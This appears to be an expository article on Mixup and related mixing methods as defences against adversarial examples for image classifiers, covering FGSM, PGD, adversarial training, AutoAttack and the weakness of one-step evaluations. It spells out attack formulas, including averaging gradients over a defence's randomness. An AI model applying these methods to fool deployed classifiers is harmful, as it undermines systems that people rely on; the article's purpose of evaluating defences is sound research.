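# Mixup and interpolation training as defences against adversarial examples

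## Mixup, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Mixup is a method for training classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. It trains a neural network on blends of two pictures, each paired with the same blend of their labels, rather than on the original labelled pictures. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) proposed the method mainly to improve accuracy on new data, but also reported that it made networks more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Later researchers applied the same blending at prediction time and combined it with adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data. Estimates of how much protection these methods give vary widely with the attack used to test them.

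### The Mixup rule

A network turns an input x into a list of probabilities, one per class, and a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far that list falls from the correct label y. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Standard training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for weights that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

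minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

This average depends on the network's output at n points and nowhere else. Zhang and colleagues argued that a large network can lower it simply by memorising those points, which leaves its behaviour just outside them unconstrained. Mixup adds training points on the straight lines between examples. The training program draws two examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) at random, together with a weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains on

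x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with label ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The labels are "one-hot" vectors, with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

In a simple example of mixup, two images have two pixels each, with brightness from 0 to 255. The first, x₁ = (200, 40), shows a cat and has the label (1, 0). The second, x₂ = (100, 240), shows a dog and has the label (0, 1). With λ = 0.7, the blended image is (0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100, 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 240) = (170, 100), and its label is (0.7, 0.3). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −0.7 log p(cat) − 0.3 log p(dog). It reaches its minimum of about 0.61 when the network predicts 70% cat and 30% dog. A prediction of 99% cat gives a loss of 1.39, so training discourages abrupt, confident predictions between the two images.

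Mixup draws the weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. The parameter α controls how thoroughly the pairs blend. At α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Below 1, most draws fall near 0 or 1, so most blends are nearly identical to one of the two original pictures, and as α shrinks towards 0, Mixup approaches standard training. When α is large, most draws fall near one half. The standard deviation of λ is 1/(2√(2α + 1)), or about 0.42 at α = 0.2, 0.29 at α = 1 and 0.12 at α = 8.

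Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved on standard training, while large values led to underfitting, in which the network fits even its training data poorly. Mixup reduced the test error of one mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. Blending only pictures of the same class did not bring the same gains, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from mixing labels. Blending three or more pictures added computation without further benefit. These error rates were measured on unaltered test pictures, and accuracy on such pictures is called clean accuracy.

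### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. To make "small" precise, researchers choose a way to measure the size of the change δ and set a limit ε on it. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example for x if the size of δ is at most ε, every pixel still has a valid brightness, and the classifier's top prediction is no longer the true class. The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x.

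Most studies measure the change to a picture in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, so a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), so an ℓ2 budget allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. The change (3, −4) has an ℓ∞ norm of 4 and an ℓ2 norm of 5. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, where a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 on that scale is 0.5. The two budgets can't be compared directly, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

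The ball, which limits how far an attack may change an input, is a convention that makes robustness measurable, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public benchmark of defences, treats robustness to these small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation, based on linear models, of why a change of 3% per pixel can matter. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x, the sum of the n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The total effect therefore grows with n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. With 3,072 values, ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the score rises by almost one unit, whereas changes with random signs would mostly cancel.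 Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

For a given network and picture, then, the attacker tries to solve

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Disturbances that nobody chose, such as camera noise, pose a different problem. There δ comes from some fixed distribution P that does not depend on the network, and the quantity of interest is an expectation:

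E[L(θ, x + δ, y)], with δ drawn from P

As long as P stays inside the ε-ball, this average can never exceed the maximum.

### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, makes one attempt at the maximisation. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss for the true label, and then uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for obtaining gradients, to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. Only the sign of each response matters. Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

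x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

If the gradient at the cat picture (200, 40) is (0.02, −0.5) and ε = 8, FGSM produces (208, 32). The second pixel has 25 times the influence of the first, but the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so both can move by the full 8. For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, this step is the worst possible change within this limit. For a network with a curved loss surface it may not be, because the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to the loss eight units away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce the best possible attack.

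Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It usually begins at a random point inside the ε-ball and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here η is the step size and Π is a projection that returns the picture to the ball if a step leaves it. Under ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Under ℓ2, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. With ε = 8 and η = 2, a pixel that starts at 200 can reach 208 in four steps but go no higher. If the gradient changes sign along the way, later steps can move the pixel back, which is not possible with a single full-size step. I-FGSM, the iterative fast gradient sign method, is almost the same but starts from the original picture.

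Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find inputs with a much higher loss than PGD does.

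### Adversarial training

The same paper wrote the defender's task as a problem with the attacker's problem inside it:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The expectation is over pictures and labels. Adversarial training solves this problem approximately. For each batch of training pictures, the program runs PGD against the current network to alter the pictures, then updates the weights using the altered pictures and their original labels. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the update when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

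Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples. A network trained with FGSM at a large ε fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. The network also had to be large enough, since small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so one weight update takes roughly eight times the computation of a standard one. Clean accuracy for the same architecture fell from 95.2% with standard training to 87.3% with adversarial training. In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) cited both drawbacks when they argued for Mixup, which adds little computation and keeps clean accuracy high, though they acknowledged that it usually gives less robustness than adversarial training.

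### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it, as FGSM and PGD both require. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, including the distribution of any random choices it makes at test time, but not the outcomes of those choices.

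A transfer attack needs no access to the target network. The attacker trains a substitute network, computes adversarial examples on it and tries them on the target, hoping that both networks make the same mistakes. Query-only attacks submit inputs to the target and use its outputs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) calls these attacks score-based if they use the target's confidence values and decision-based if they use only the predicted label.

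When a defence adds something to an existing classifier, its measured robustness also depends on whether the attacker takes the addition into account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes a "zero-knowledge" adversary, who is unaware of the defence and computes adversarial examples on the unprotected network. Pang and colleagues call such tests oblivious attacks. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed for the particular defence under test. Surviving an oblivious attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a real attacker may learn of the defence and adjust.

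An adaptive attack can still be weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences, one of them based on Mixup. Almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks by the researchers who proposed them, but all thirteen lost a substantial part of their claimed accuracy under the new attacks. A common fault in the original tests was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, and most amounted to gradient descent on a better-chosen loss.

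Random defences call for one particular adaptation. Suppose the defence makes a random choice r every time it classifies a picture, such as which noise to add. The gradient then differs from run to run, and a step that helps against one draw may do nothing against the next. The attacker's remedy is to average over many draws:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

The technique is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. It looks for a change to the input that works on average over the defence's random choices, and an attacker who knows the distribution of those choices can compute it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, averaged 20 gradients at each step when testing randomised defences. One defence that combined randomness with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 52.8% under attack,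 but they measured 26.3%.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper limit

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly at every point of the ε-ball. Nobody can check every point, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures on which it fails. Each success proves that an adversarial example exists, but the attack may also fail on a picture that has one. The measured figure can therefore be too high but never too low, and a stronger attack can only lower it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

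Measured robustness can differ very widely from true robustness under gradient masking, where the network's gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that still exist within the budget.

Even sheer confidence can produce it. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to almost nothing, and in computer arithmetic it can round to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

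DLR = −(z_y − max of the other z) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the raw score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the fraction unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy, their gradient attack reduced accuracy to 79.67% when it used cross-entropy loss and to 41.16% when it used a DLR loss.

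Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, meant to catch failures of this kind without any tuning by the user. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, a form of PGD that starts with steps of size 2ε, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted form of the DLR loss to try to push each picture into nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients, using up to 5,000 queries per picture. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and obtained a lower accuracy than originally reported in every case but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

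The table shows how much the measured robustness of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network varies with the choice of attack alone. All attacks have the same ℓ∞ budget of 8. The last row comes from Croce and Hein's test of the released version of the network, and the other rows come from the original paper.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Transfer from a network with standard training, 7-step PGD | 86.0% |
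| Transfer from a separately trained copy, 7-step PGD | 64.2% |
| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% |

A reader who saw only the FGSM row would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least twelve percentage points.

Accuracy under AutoAttack was less than two percentage points lower than under 20-step PGD, so Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD was nearly correct for their own network, but it fails for networks with masked gradients.

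Current practice still builds on these tools. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) attacks a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy at the same ℓ∞ budget. APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 70.28%, the untargeted DLR version to 68.23% and the targeted version to 67.29%. The targeted attack took about 1,940 seconds on a modern graphics processor, while the other two took roughly 275 each. The paper's variant, which switches from cross-entropy to DLR partway through, reached 67.44% in the shorter time. For a well-made adversarially trained network, then, a faster attack may overstate robustness by about three points, compared with a gap of more than 38 points for the network with the vanishing gradients.

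In rare cases, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST that had been proved to classify at least 93.32% of test digits correctly under any perturbation up to ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. At the time, defences with such proofs could not match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed.

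Researchers disagree about how far a fixed set of attacks can replace an adaptive one. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no expert judgement, and theirs, AutoAttack, exposed several broken defences without any adjustment. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Croce and Hein's work lends this some support, since they had to add gradient averaging, drop FAB and modify Square Attack to test randomised defences. They claim only that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defence. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard lists the AutoAttack result for each defence beside the best known accuracy, which can come from another attack.

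## What Mixup-trained networks gain against one-step and repeated attacks

A network trained with Mixup usually makes fewer mistakes under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, than one with standard training. This advantage largely disappears under attacks that take many smaller steps within the same limit on the perturbation's size. The paper that introduced Mixup reported both findings, but several groups that later proposed new mixing methods have relied mainly on the one-step test.

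### The original experiment on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They trained three copies, two in the standard way and one with Mixup. For the white-box test, they attacked one standard network and the Mixup network, each with adversarial examples computed from its own gradients. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to ε = 4. The repeated attack, I-FGSM, took ten steps of equal size. For the transfer test, they computed adversarial examples on one standard network and tried them on the other two networks.

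The results are error rates. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the true class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Attack (ε = 4) | Measure | Standard training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | Top-1 error | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| White-box FGSM | Top-5 error | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| White-box I-FGSM, 10 steps | Top-1 error | 99.9% | 99.6% |
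| White-box I-FGSM, 10 steps | Top-5 error | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Transfer FGSM | Top-1 error | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Transfer FGSM | Top-5 error | 24.8% | 17.4% |
| Transfer I-FGSM, 10 steps | Top-1 error | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| Transfer I-FGSM, 10 steps | Top-5 error | 18.1% | 11.8% |

Under white-box FGSM, the Mixup network's top-1 error was 15.5 percentage points lower than the standard network's. Under the ten-step attack, the standard network classified 0.1% of images correctly and the Mixup network 0.4%, but the Mixup network's top-5 error was 2.4 points higher. That increase may be due to chance, since the comparison involves only one network of each kind.

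The I-FGSM result is much firmer evidence than the FGSM result. A measured robust accuracy can be too high but never too low, so an error of 99.6% shows that the Mixup network fails on almost every input within this budget. However, because both networks are wrong nearly all the time, the experiment cannot reveal a modest difference between them. The Mixup network might need slightly larger changes than the standard one before it fails, and a test at budgets well below 4 could detect that.

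Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that neither network resists white-box I-FGSM, but they concluded that Mixup networks are "significantly more robust" in both the white-box and the transfer setting. Only the FGSM results support this conclusion for the white-box setting.

They also put the FGSM result as a ratio and called the Mixup network 2.7 times more robust in terms of top-1 error. The number is in fact a ratio of accuracies:

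(100 − 75.2) / (100 − 90.7) = 24.8 / 9.3 ≈ 2.7

The ratio of the errors is 90.7 / 75.2, or about 1.2. Ratios of accuracies can become very large when both accuracies are close to zero. Under I-FGSM, the ratio of accuracies would make the Mixup network four times as robust as the standard one, although the attack fools the Mixup network on 996 pictures out of 1,000. For the transfer attacks, Zhang and colleagues give a factor of 1.25 under FGSM and an advantage of about 40% under I-FGSM. The choice of ratio hardly matters here, because accuracies give 1.26 and 1.38, and errors give 1.24 and 1.40. Differences in percentage points are a safer way to compare any of these results.

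### Why the transfer result is hard to interpret

In the transfer test, Mixup lowered error by 11.0 points under FGSM and 16.4 under I-FGSM. ResNet-101 misclassified about 22% of unaltered ImageNet pictures after standard training and about 21% after Mixup, so part of each error rate is unrelated to the attack. Excluding those mistakes, the transferred FGSM examples added roughly 35 points of error to the second standard network and 25 to the Mixup network.

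The test's design leaves two possible explanations for the gap. Mixup may have made the network harder to fool, or the attacks may have worked better on the second standard network because it closely resembled the network on which Zhang and colleagues had computed them. The two standard networks shared an architecture, a dataset and a training method, while the Mixup network was trained differently. Attacks are likely to transfer better between networks that have learned similar functions.

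In Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests on CIFAR-10, attacks computed on a separately trained copy of their adversarially trained network lowered the original's accuracy by almost 22 points more than attacks computed on a network with standard training. Both sets of attacks were tested on the same network, so the difference came entirely from the choice of source.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by computing attacks on a standard network and a Mixup network, then testing both sets on newly trained networks of each kind. If the Mixup target did better against both sets, Mixup itself would explain the advantage. If each target did worst against attacks from its own kind of network, the advantage would come from the mismatch between source and target. Zhang and colleagues ran only the half of this design in which the source is a standard network. A real attacker who suspected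 that the target used Mixup could train a Mixup substitute.

The I-FGSM results somewhat support the mismatch explanation. On the second standard network, ten steps did about as much damage as one, with errors of 57.3% and 57.0%. On the Mixup network, ten steps did less damage than one, with errors of 40.9% and 46.0%. Mixup's transfer advantage was therefore largest against I-FGSM, even though I-FGSM defeats the Mixup network almost completely when the attacker uses that network's own gradients. One plausible reason is that repeated steps fit the change more closely to the source network, which makes it less effective on a network trained differently. White-box I-FGSM found adversarial examples within ε = 4 for nearly every picture, so the low transfer error can't mean that such examples are scarce.

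### One-step gains on other datasets and networks

*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) extended the blending to layers inside the network. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation. For each batch, Manifold Mixup picks a layer at random, blends the representations of pairs of pictures at that layer, and trains the whole network to output their labels blended in the same proportions. When the chosen layer is the input, the method is ordinary Mixup.

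On CIFAR-10, Verma and colleagues measured an accuracy under FGSM of 36.32% without mixing, 71.51% with Mixup and 77.50% with Manifold Mixup. Two years later, in *Puzzle Mix*, Kim, Choo and Song (2020) retrained both methods as baselines for a new method. The table shows both groups' results and the original ImageNet result, with errors converted to accuracies. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small pictures from ImageNet in 200 classes. PreActResNet18 is an 18-layer network, and the two WideResNets have more channels in each layer.

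| Dataset and network | Source | Budget (0–255 scale) | Standard training | Mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 9.3% | 24.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | Verma and colleagues | not stated | 36.3% | 71.5% | 77.5% |
| SVHN, WideResNet20-10 | Verma and colleagues | not stated | 21.5% | 57.0% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet18 | Verma and colleagues | not stated | – | 40.7% | 45.0% |
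| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet18 | Kim and colleagues | 8 | 11.1% | 29.9% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-10 | Kim and colleagues | 8 | 36.1% | 43.4% | 39.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet18 | Kim and colleagues | 4 | 8.2% | 11.3% | 10.8% |

Mixup beat standard training under FGSM in every row that allows the comparison, so different groups can reproduce the one-step gain. The gain varies widely, from about 3 points on Tiny-ImageNet to about 35 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

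The choice of network can matter more than Mixup. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests with standard training, the wide network's FGSM accuracy was 36.1%, 25 points higher than the 18-layer network's. Even with Mixup, the 18-layer network reached only 29.9%. Training length also differed, with 400 passes through the data for the wide network and 1,200 for the 18-layer one. Neither a wider network nor a shorter training run is a defence against adversarial examples, so if such choices can move FGSM accuracy by 25 points, a gain of 7 or even 19 points from Mixup is weak evidence of robustness.

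The two groups also ranked the methods differently. Manifold Mixup beat Mixup in all three of Verma and colleagues' tests but did worse in all three of Kim and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-100, both groups used the same 18-layer architecture, and Kim and colleagues followed the earlier training protocol, but Manifold Mixup's accuracy under FGSM was 45.0% in Verma and colleagues' paper and 26.9% in Kim and colleagues' paper. A smaller attack budget in the earlier tests might explain their higher figures, but it less obviously explains the reversed ranking.

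Results for other forms of mixing are just as uneven. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (Lewy and Mańdziuk, 2021) distinguishes pixel-wise mixing, which averages two whole pictures as Mixup does, from patch-wise mixing, which joins pieces of different pictures. CutMix, a well-known patch-wise method, pastes a random rectangle from one picture into another and weights the labels by area. In Kim and colleagues' tests on the wide CIFAR-100 network, CutMix reduced the clean error from 21.1% to 17.5% but also reduced FGSM accuracy from 36.1% to 20.7%. On the 18-layer network, it raised FGSM accuracy from 11.1% to 13.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM accuracy was 12.8% with CutMix and 11.3% with Mixup.

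Puzzle Mix itself is a more elaborate patch-wise method. It uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which regions of each picture matter most to the network, a property called saliency. It then looks for a mask z that shows the important regions of both pictures, and for rearrangements Π₀ and Π₁ that move those regions to places where the mask leaves them visible. The blended picture is

h(x₀, x₁) = (1 − z) ⊙ Π₀ᵀx₀ + z ⊙ Π₁ᵀx₁

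where ⊙ multiplies region by region. On the wide CIFAR-100 network, Puzzle Mix had the lowest clean error of the methods in the comparison, 15.95%. Its FGSM accuracy was 36.3%, practically the same as with standard training and seven points below plain Mixup.

### Repeated attacks on mixing methods

Beside their FGSM accuracies for CIFAR-10, Verma and colleagues placed the 56.1% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training with seven-step PGD. On these figures alone, Mixup at 71.5% and Manifold Mixup at 77.5% would seem to be better defences than adversarial training, at a fraction of the cost. (On SVHN the comparison came out the other way, with 72.8% for PGD training and 65.9% for Manifold Mixup.)

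Repeated attacks reverse this ranking. Mądry and colleagues' network still classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under 20-step PGD. Verma and colleagues found that Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve robustness against multi-step attacks such as PGD, although they gave no accuracies for that test. Standard training gives very little protection against such attacks (the standard ImageNet network was only 0.1% accurate under I-FGSM), so a method that doesn't clearly improve on it also gives very little.

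Verma and colleagues had expected something like this, because mixing trains the network only along the directions from one example to another, while an attacker may move a picture in any direction. They suggested that the blended examples might still overlap with some adversarial examples, which would force an attacker to search more directions and use more computation. They described their result as robustness to single-step attacks and warned readers not to confuse it with full adversarial robustness.

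Verma and colleagues also checked for gradient masking with a test recommended by Athalye and colleagues, which runs PGD with no limit on the total change to the image. Such an attack can turn any picture into a clear example of another class, so it should bring accuracy down to about zero if the gradients are useful. After 200 steps of size 0.01, accuracy was 1% for the Mixup network and 0% for the Manifold Mixup network. They took this as evidence that gradient masking was not the main source of the networks' gains against FGSM.

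The unbounded check only rules out gradients so badly broken that the attack never succeeds. It doesn't test whether the gradient at the original picture points towards an adversarial example inside a small ε-ball, and FGSM accuracy depends entirely on that gradient. A network can therefore pass the check even if its gradient misdirects a one-step attack.

### Adding adversarial examples to a fraction of training

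Puzzle Mix has an optional extension that brings in some adversarial training. The method already computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pictures in order to find the salient regions, so Kim and colleagues use the same gradient to build adversarial examples at no further cost. For each of the two pictures in a blend, the training program proceeds as follows:

1. It decides with probability p whether to attack the picture.
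2. If so, it adds random noise of up to ε to every pixel and computes the gradient at the noisy picture.
3. It moves each pixel by a fixed step along the sign of the gradient, then clips the total change to ε.
4. It multiplies the change by a random number between 0 and 1, adds it to the original picture and blends the result with the other picture.

For CIFAR-100, the training program attacks each picture independently with probability p = 0.1, using a budget of 10/255 and a step of 12/255. About 19% of the blends therefore contain at least one attacked picture, whereas full adversarial training attacks every picture.

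With this extension, the FGSM error on the wide CIFAR-100 network fell from 63.7% to 47.2%, while the clean error hardly changed. Only a version trained for half as long had a lower FGSM error in the comparison, at 46.95%. Kim and colleagues then compared three variants under FGSM at 8/255 and under seven-step PGD with steps of 2/255, presumably with the same 8/255 limit. The table again gives accuracies.

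| Variant of Puzzle Mix with adversarial examples | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decision for each picture, randomly scaled change | 84.0% | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| Separate decision for each picture, full-size change | 83.6% | 56.8% | 8.8% |
| One decision for both pictures | 83.3% | 34.1% | 6.0% |

A network that classified more than half of the pictures correctly under FGSM was wrong on about nine in ten under PGD. This 43-point gap is much larger than the six-point gap between FGSM and seven-step PGD for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, although the datasets differ. The variant with the full-size change had the best FGSM accuracy but a lower PGD accuracy than the randomly scaled one, so a researcher who used FGSM to choose between them would have picked the one weaker against PGD. Training that includes one-step adversarial examples also prepares the network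 specifically for one-step attacks such as FGSM.

Attacking more of the training images further improves accuracy against FGSM but lowers clean accuracy. When Kim and colleagues raised the share of attacked images, p, from 0 to 0.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, the FGSM error at 4/255 fell from 92.7% to 79.8%, while the clean error rose from 37.6% to 40.5%.

They also tested several mixing methods on CIFAR-100 against PGD with a budget of 4/255. Puzzle Mix performed best, but it was the only method they had trained with adversarial examples. Its advantage may come more from those examples than from the way it blends images. The same problem affects their broader claim that Puzzle Mix is more robust than other mixing methods. In their FGSM comparisons, plain Mixup beat Puzzle Mix trained without adversarial examples on all three combinations of dataset and network.

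### Tests of newer mixing methods

The one-step test was still in use in 2026. *S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that works mostly within a single picture. It cuts out salient patches, blends them with fractal patterns, rotates or blurs parts of them, enlarges them and mixes them back into the same picture, leaving the label unchanged. Training randomly switches to ordinary Mixup, CutMix or a related method instead. The paper compared ResNet-18 networks trained with six mixing methods.

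| Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.5% | 11.8% |
| FMix | 78.9% | 11.7% |
| Puzzle Mix | 80.0% | 19.5% |
| AutoMix | 80.0% | 17.3% |
| AdAutoMix | 81.6% | 24.3% |
| S²-FracMix | 82.7% | 27.5% |

The comparison does not give the FGSM budget. Puzzle Mix's 19.5% is close to the 20.5% that Kim and colleagues measured at 8/255 with a similar network on CIFAR-100, which suggests the budget may have been the same but does not confirm it. The comparison also leaves out standard training and plain Mixup, so it shows how the six methods rank but not how much any of them gained over those baselines.

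Islam and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests that S²-FracMix should help more under corruption and adversarial noise than on clean pictures. As support, they note that it lowered FGSM error by 3.14 points relative to AdAutoMix but raised clean accuracy by only 1.19 points. The order reverses when the gains are measured as a share of AdAutoMix's errors, because AdAutoMix made far more errors under FGSM than on clean pictures. By that measure, S²-FracMix reduced errors by about 4% under FGSM and 6% on clean pictures.

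A separate safety comparison in the same paper includes plain Mixup and gives much higher errors. It follows the evaluation protocol of PixMix, an earlier method that blends fractals into whole pictures. Under the heading "Adversaries", the error is 97.4% for Mixup, 97.0% for CutMix, 92.9% for PixMix and 89.2% for S²-FracMix, the best method. Islam and colleagues don't name the attack or its budget, and they never mention PGD or AutoAttack, so it is unclear how strong this test is.

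Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) soon extended their method in *InstructMixup*, adding a generative model that edits the salient patches before training. They claim consistent improvements on adversarially perturbed inputs. They follow AdAutoMix's evaluation protocol, as they did in the FGSM test of S²-FracMix.

This habit of reusing earlier protocols helps explain why researchers still use FGSM. Kim and colleagues chose it to compare their results fairly with those of Mixup, Manifold Mixup and CutMix, and Islam and colleagues gave the same reason for following AdAutoMix. A shared test makes it easier to rank methods, but a ranking under FGSM is weak evidence of accuracy under PGD. Researchers could keep the old comparison and also report results under a multi-step attack, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2017.

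## The theory that Mixup limits a network's sensitivity to small changes

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, offered a mathematical explanation for Mixup's gains against one-step attacks. (A different Zhang and colleagues introduced Mixup.) The paper proved that, to a second-order approximation, the Mixup loss is at least as large as the loss under a small adversarial change to each training picture. Lowering the Mixup loss therefore limits how far such a change can raise the loss. However, the size of the change depends on the network, and for a linear classifier it is always too small to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

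### Mixup as a random move with an unchanged label

The analysis begins by rewriting the Mixup loss. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so training on the earlier blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the same average effect as labelling it "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. The blend labelled "cat" is the cat picture moved 30% of the way towards the dog picture with its label unchanged, and the blend labelled "dog" is the dog picture moved 70% of the way towards the cat picture.

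Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, turned this observation into a general equivalence. Directional adversarial training takes a training picture x, picks another picture r at random, and trains on sx + (1 − s)r with the label of x. If Mixup draws λ with density p, the two methods have the same expected loss when s has the density

q(s) = s · (p(s) + p(1 − s))

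For Mixup's usual Beta(α, α), this gives a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution. At α = 1 the density is 2s, so short moves are more common than long ones, and a picture moves on average a third of the way towards the other.

The name is misleading, because the procedure doesn't search for a harmful change. The direction of each move is random, and the moves are long. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, so two random pictures are roughly 20 apart in ℓ2 distance. A move of a third of that distance is more than ten times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but very little of it may be in the direction the network is most sensitive to.

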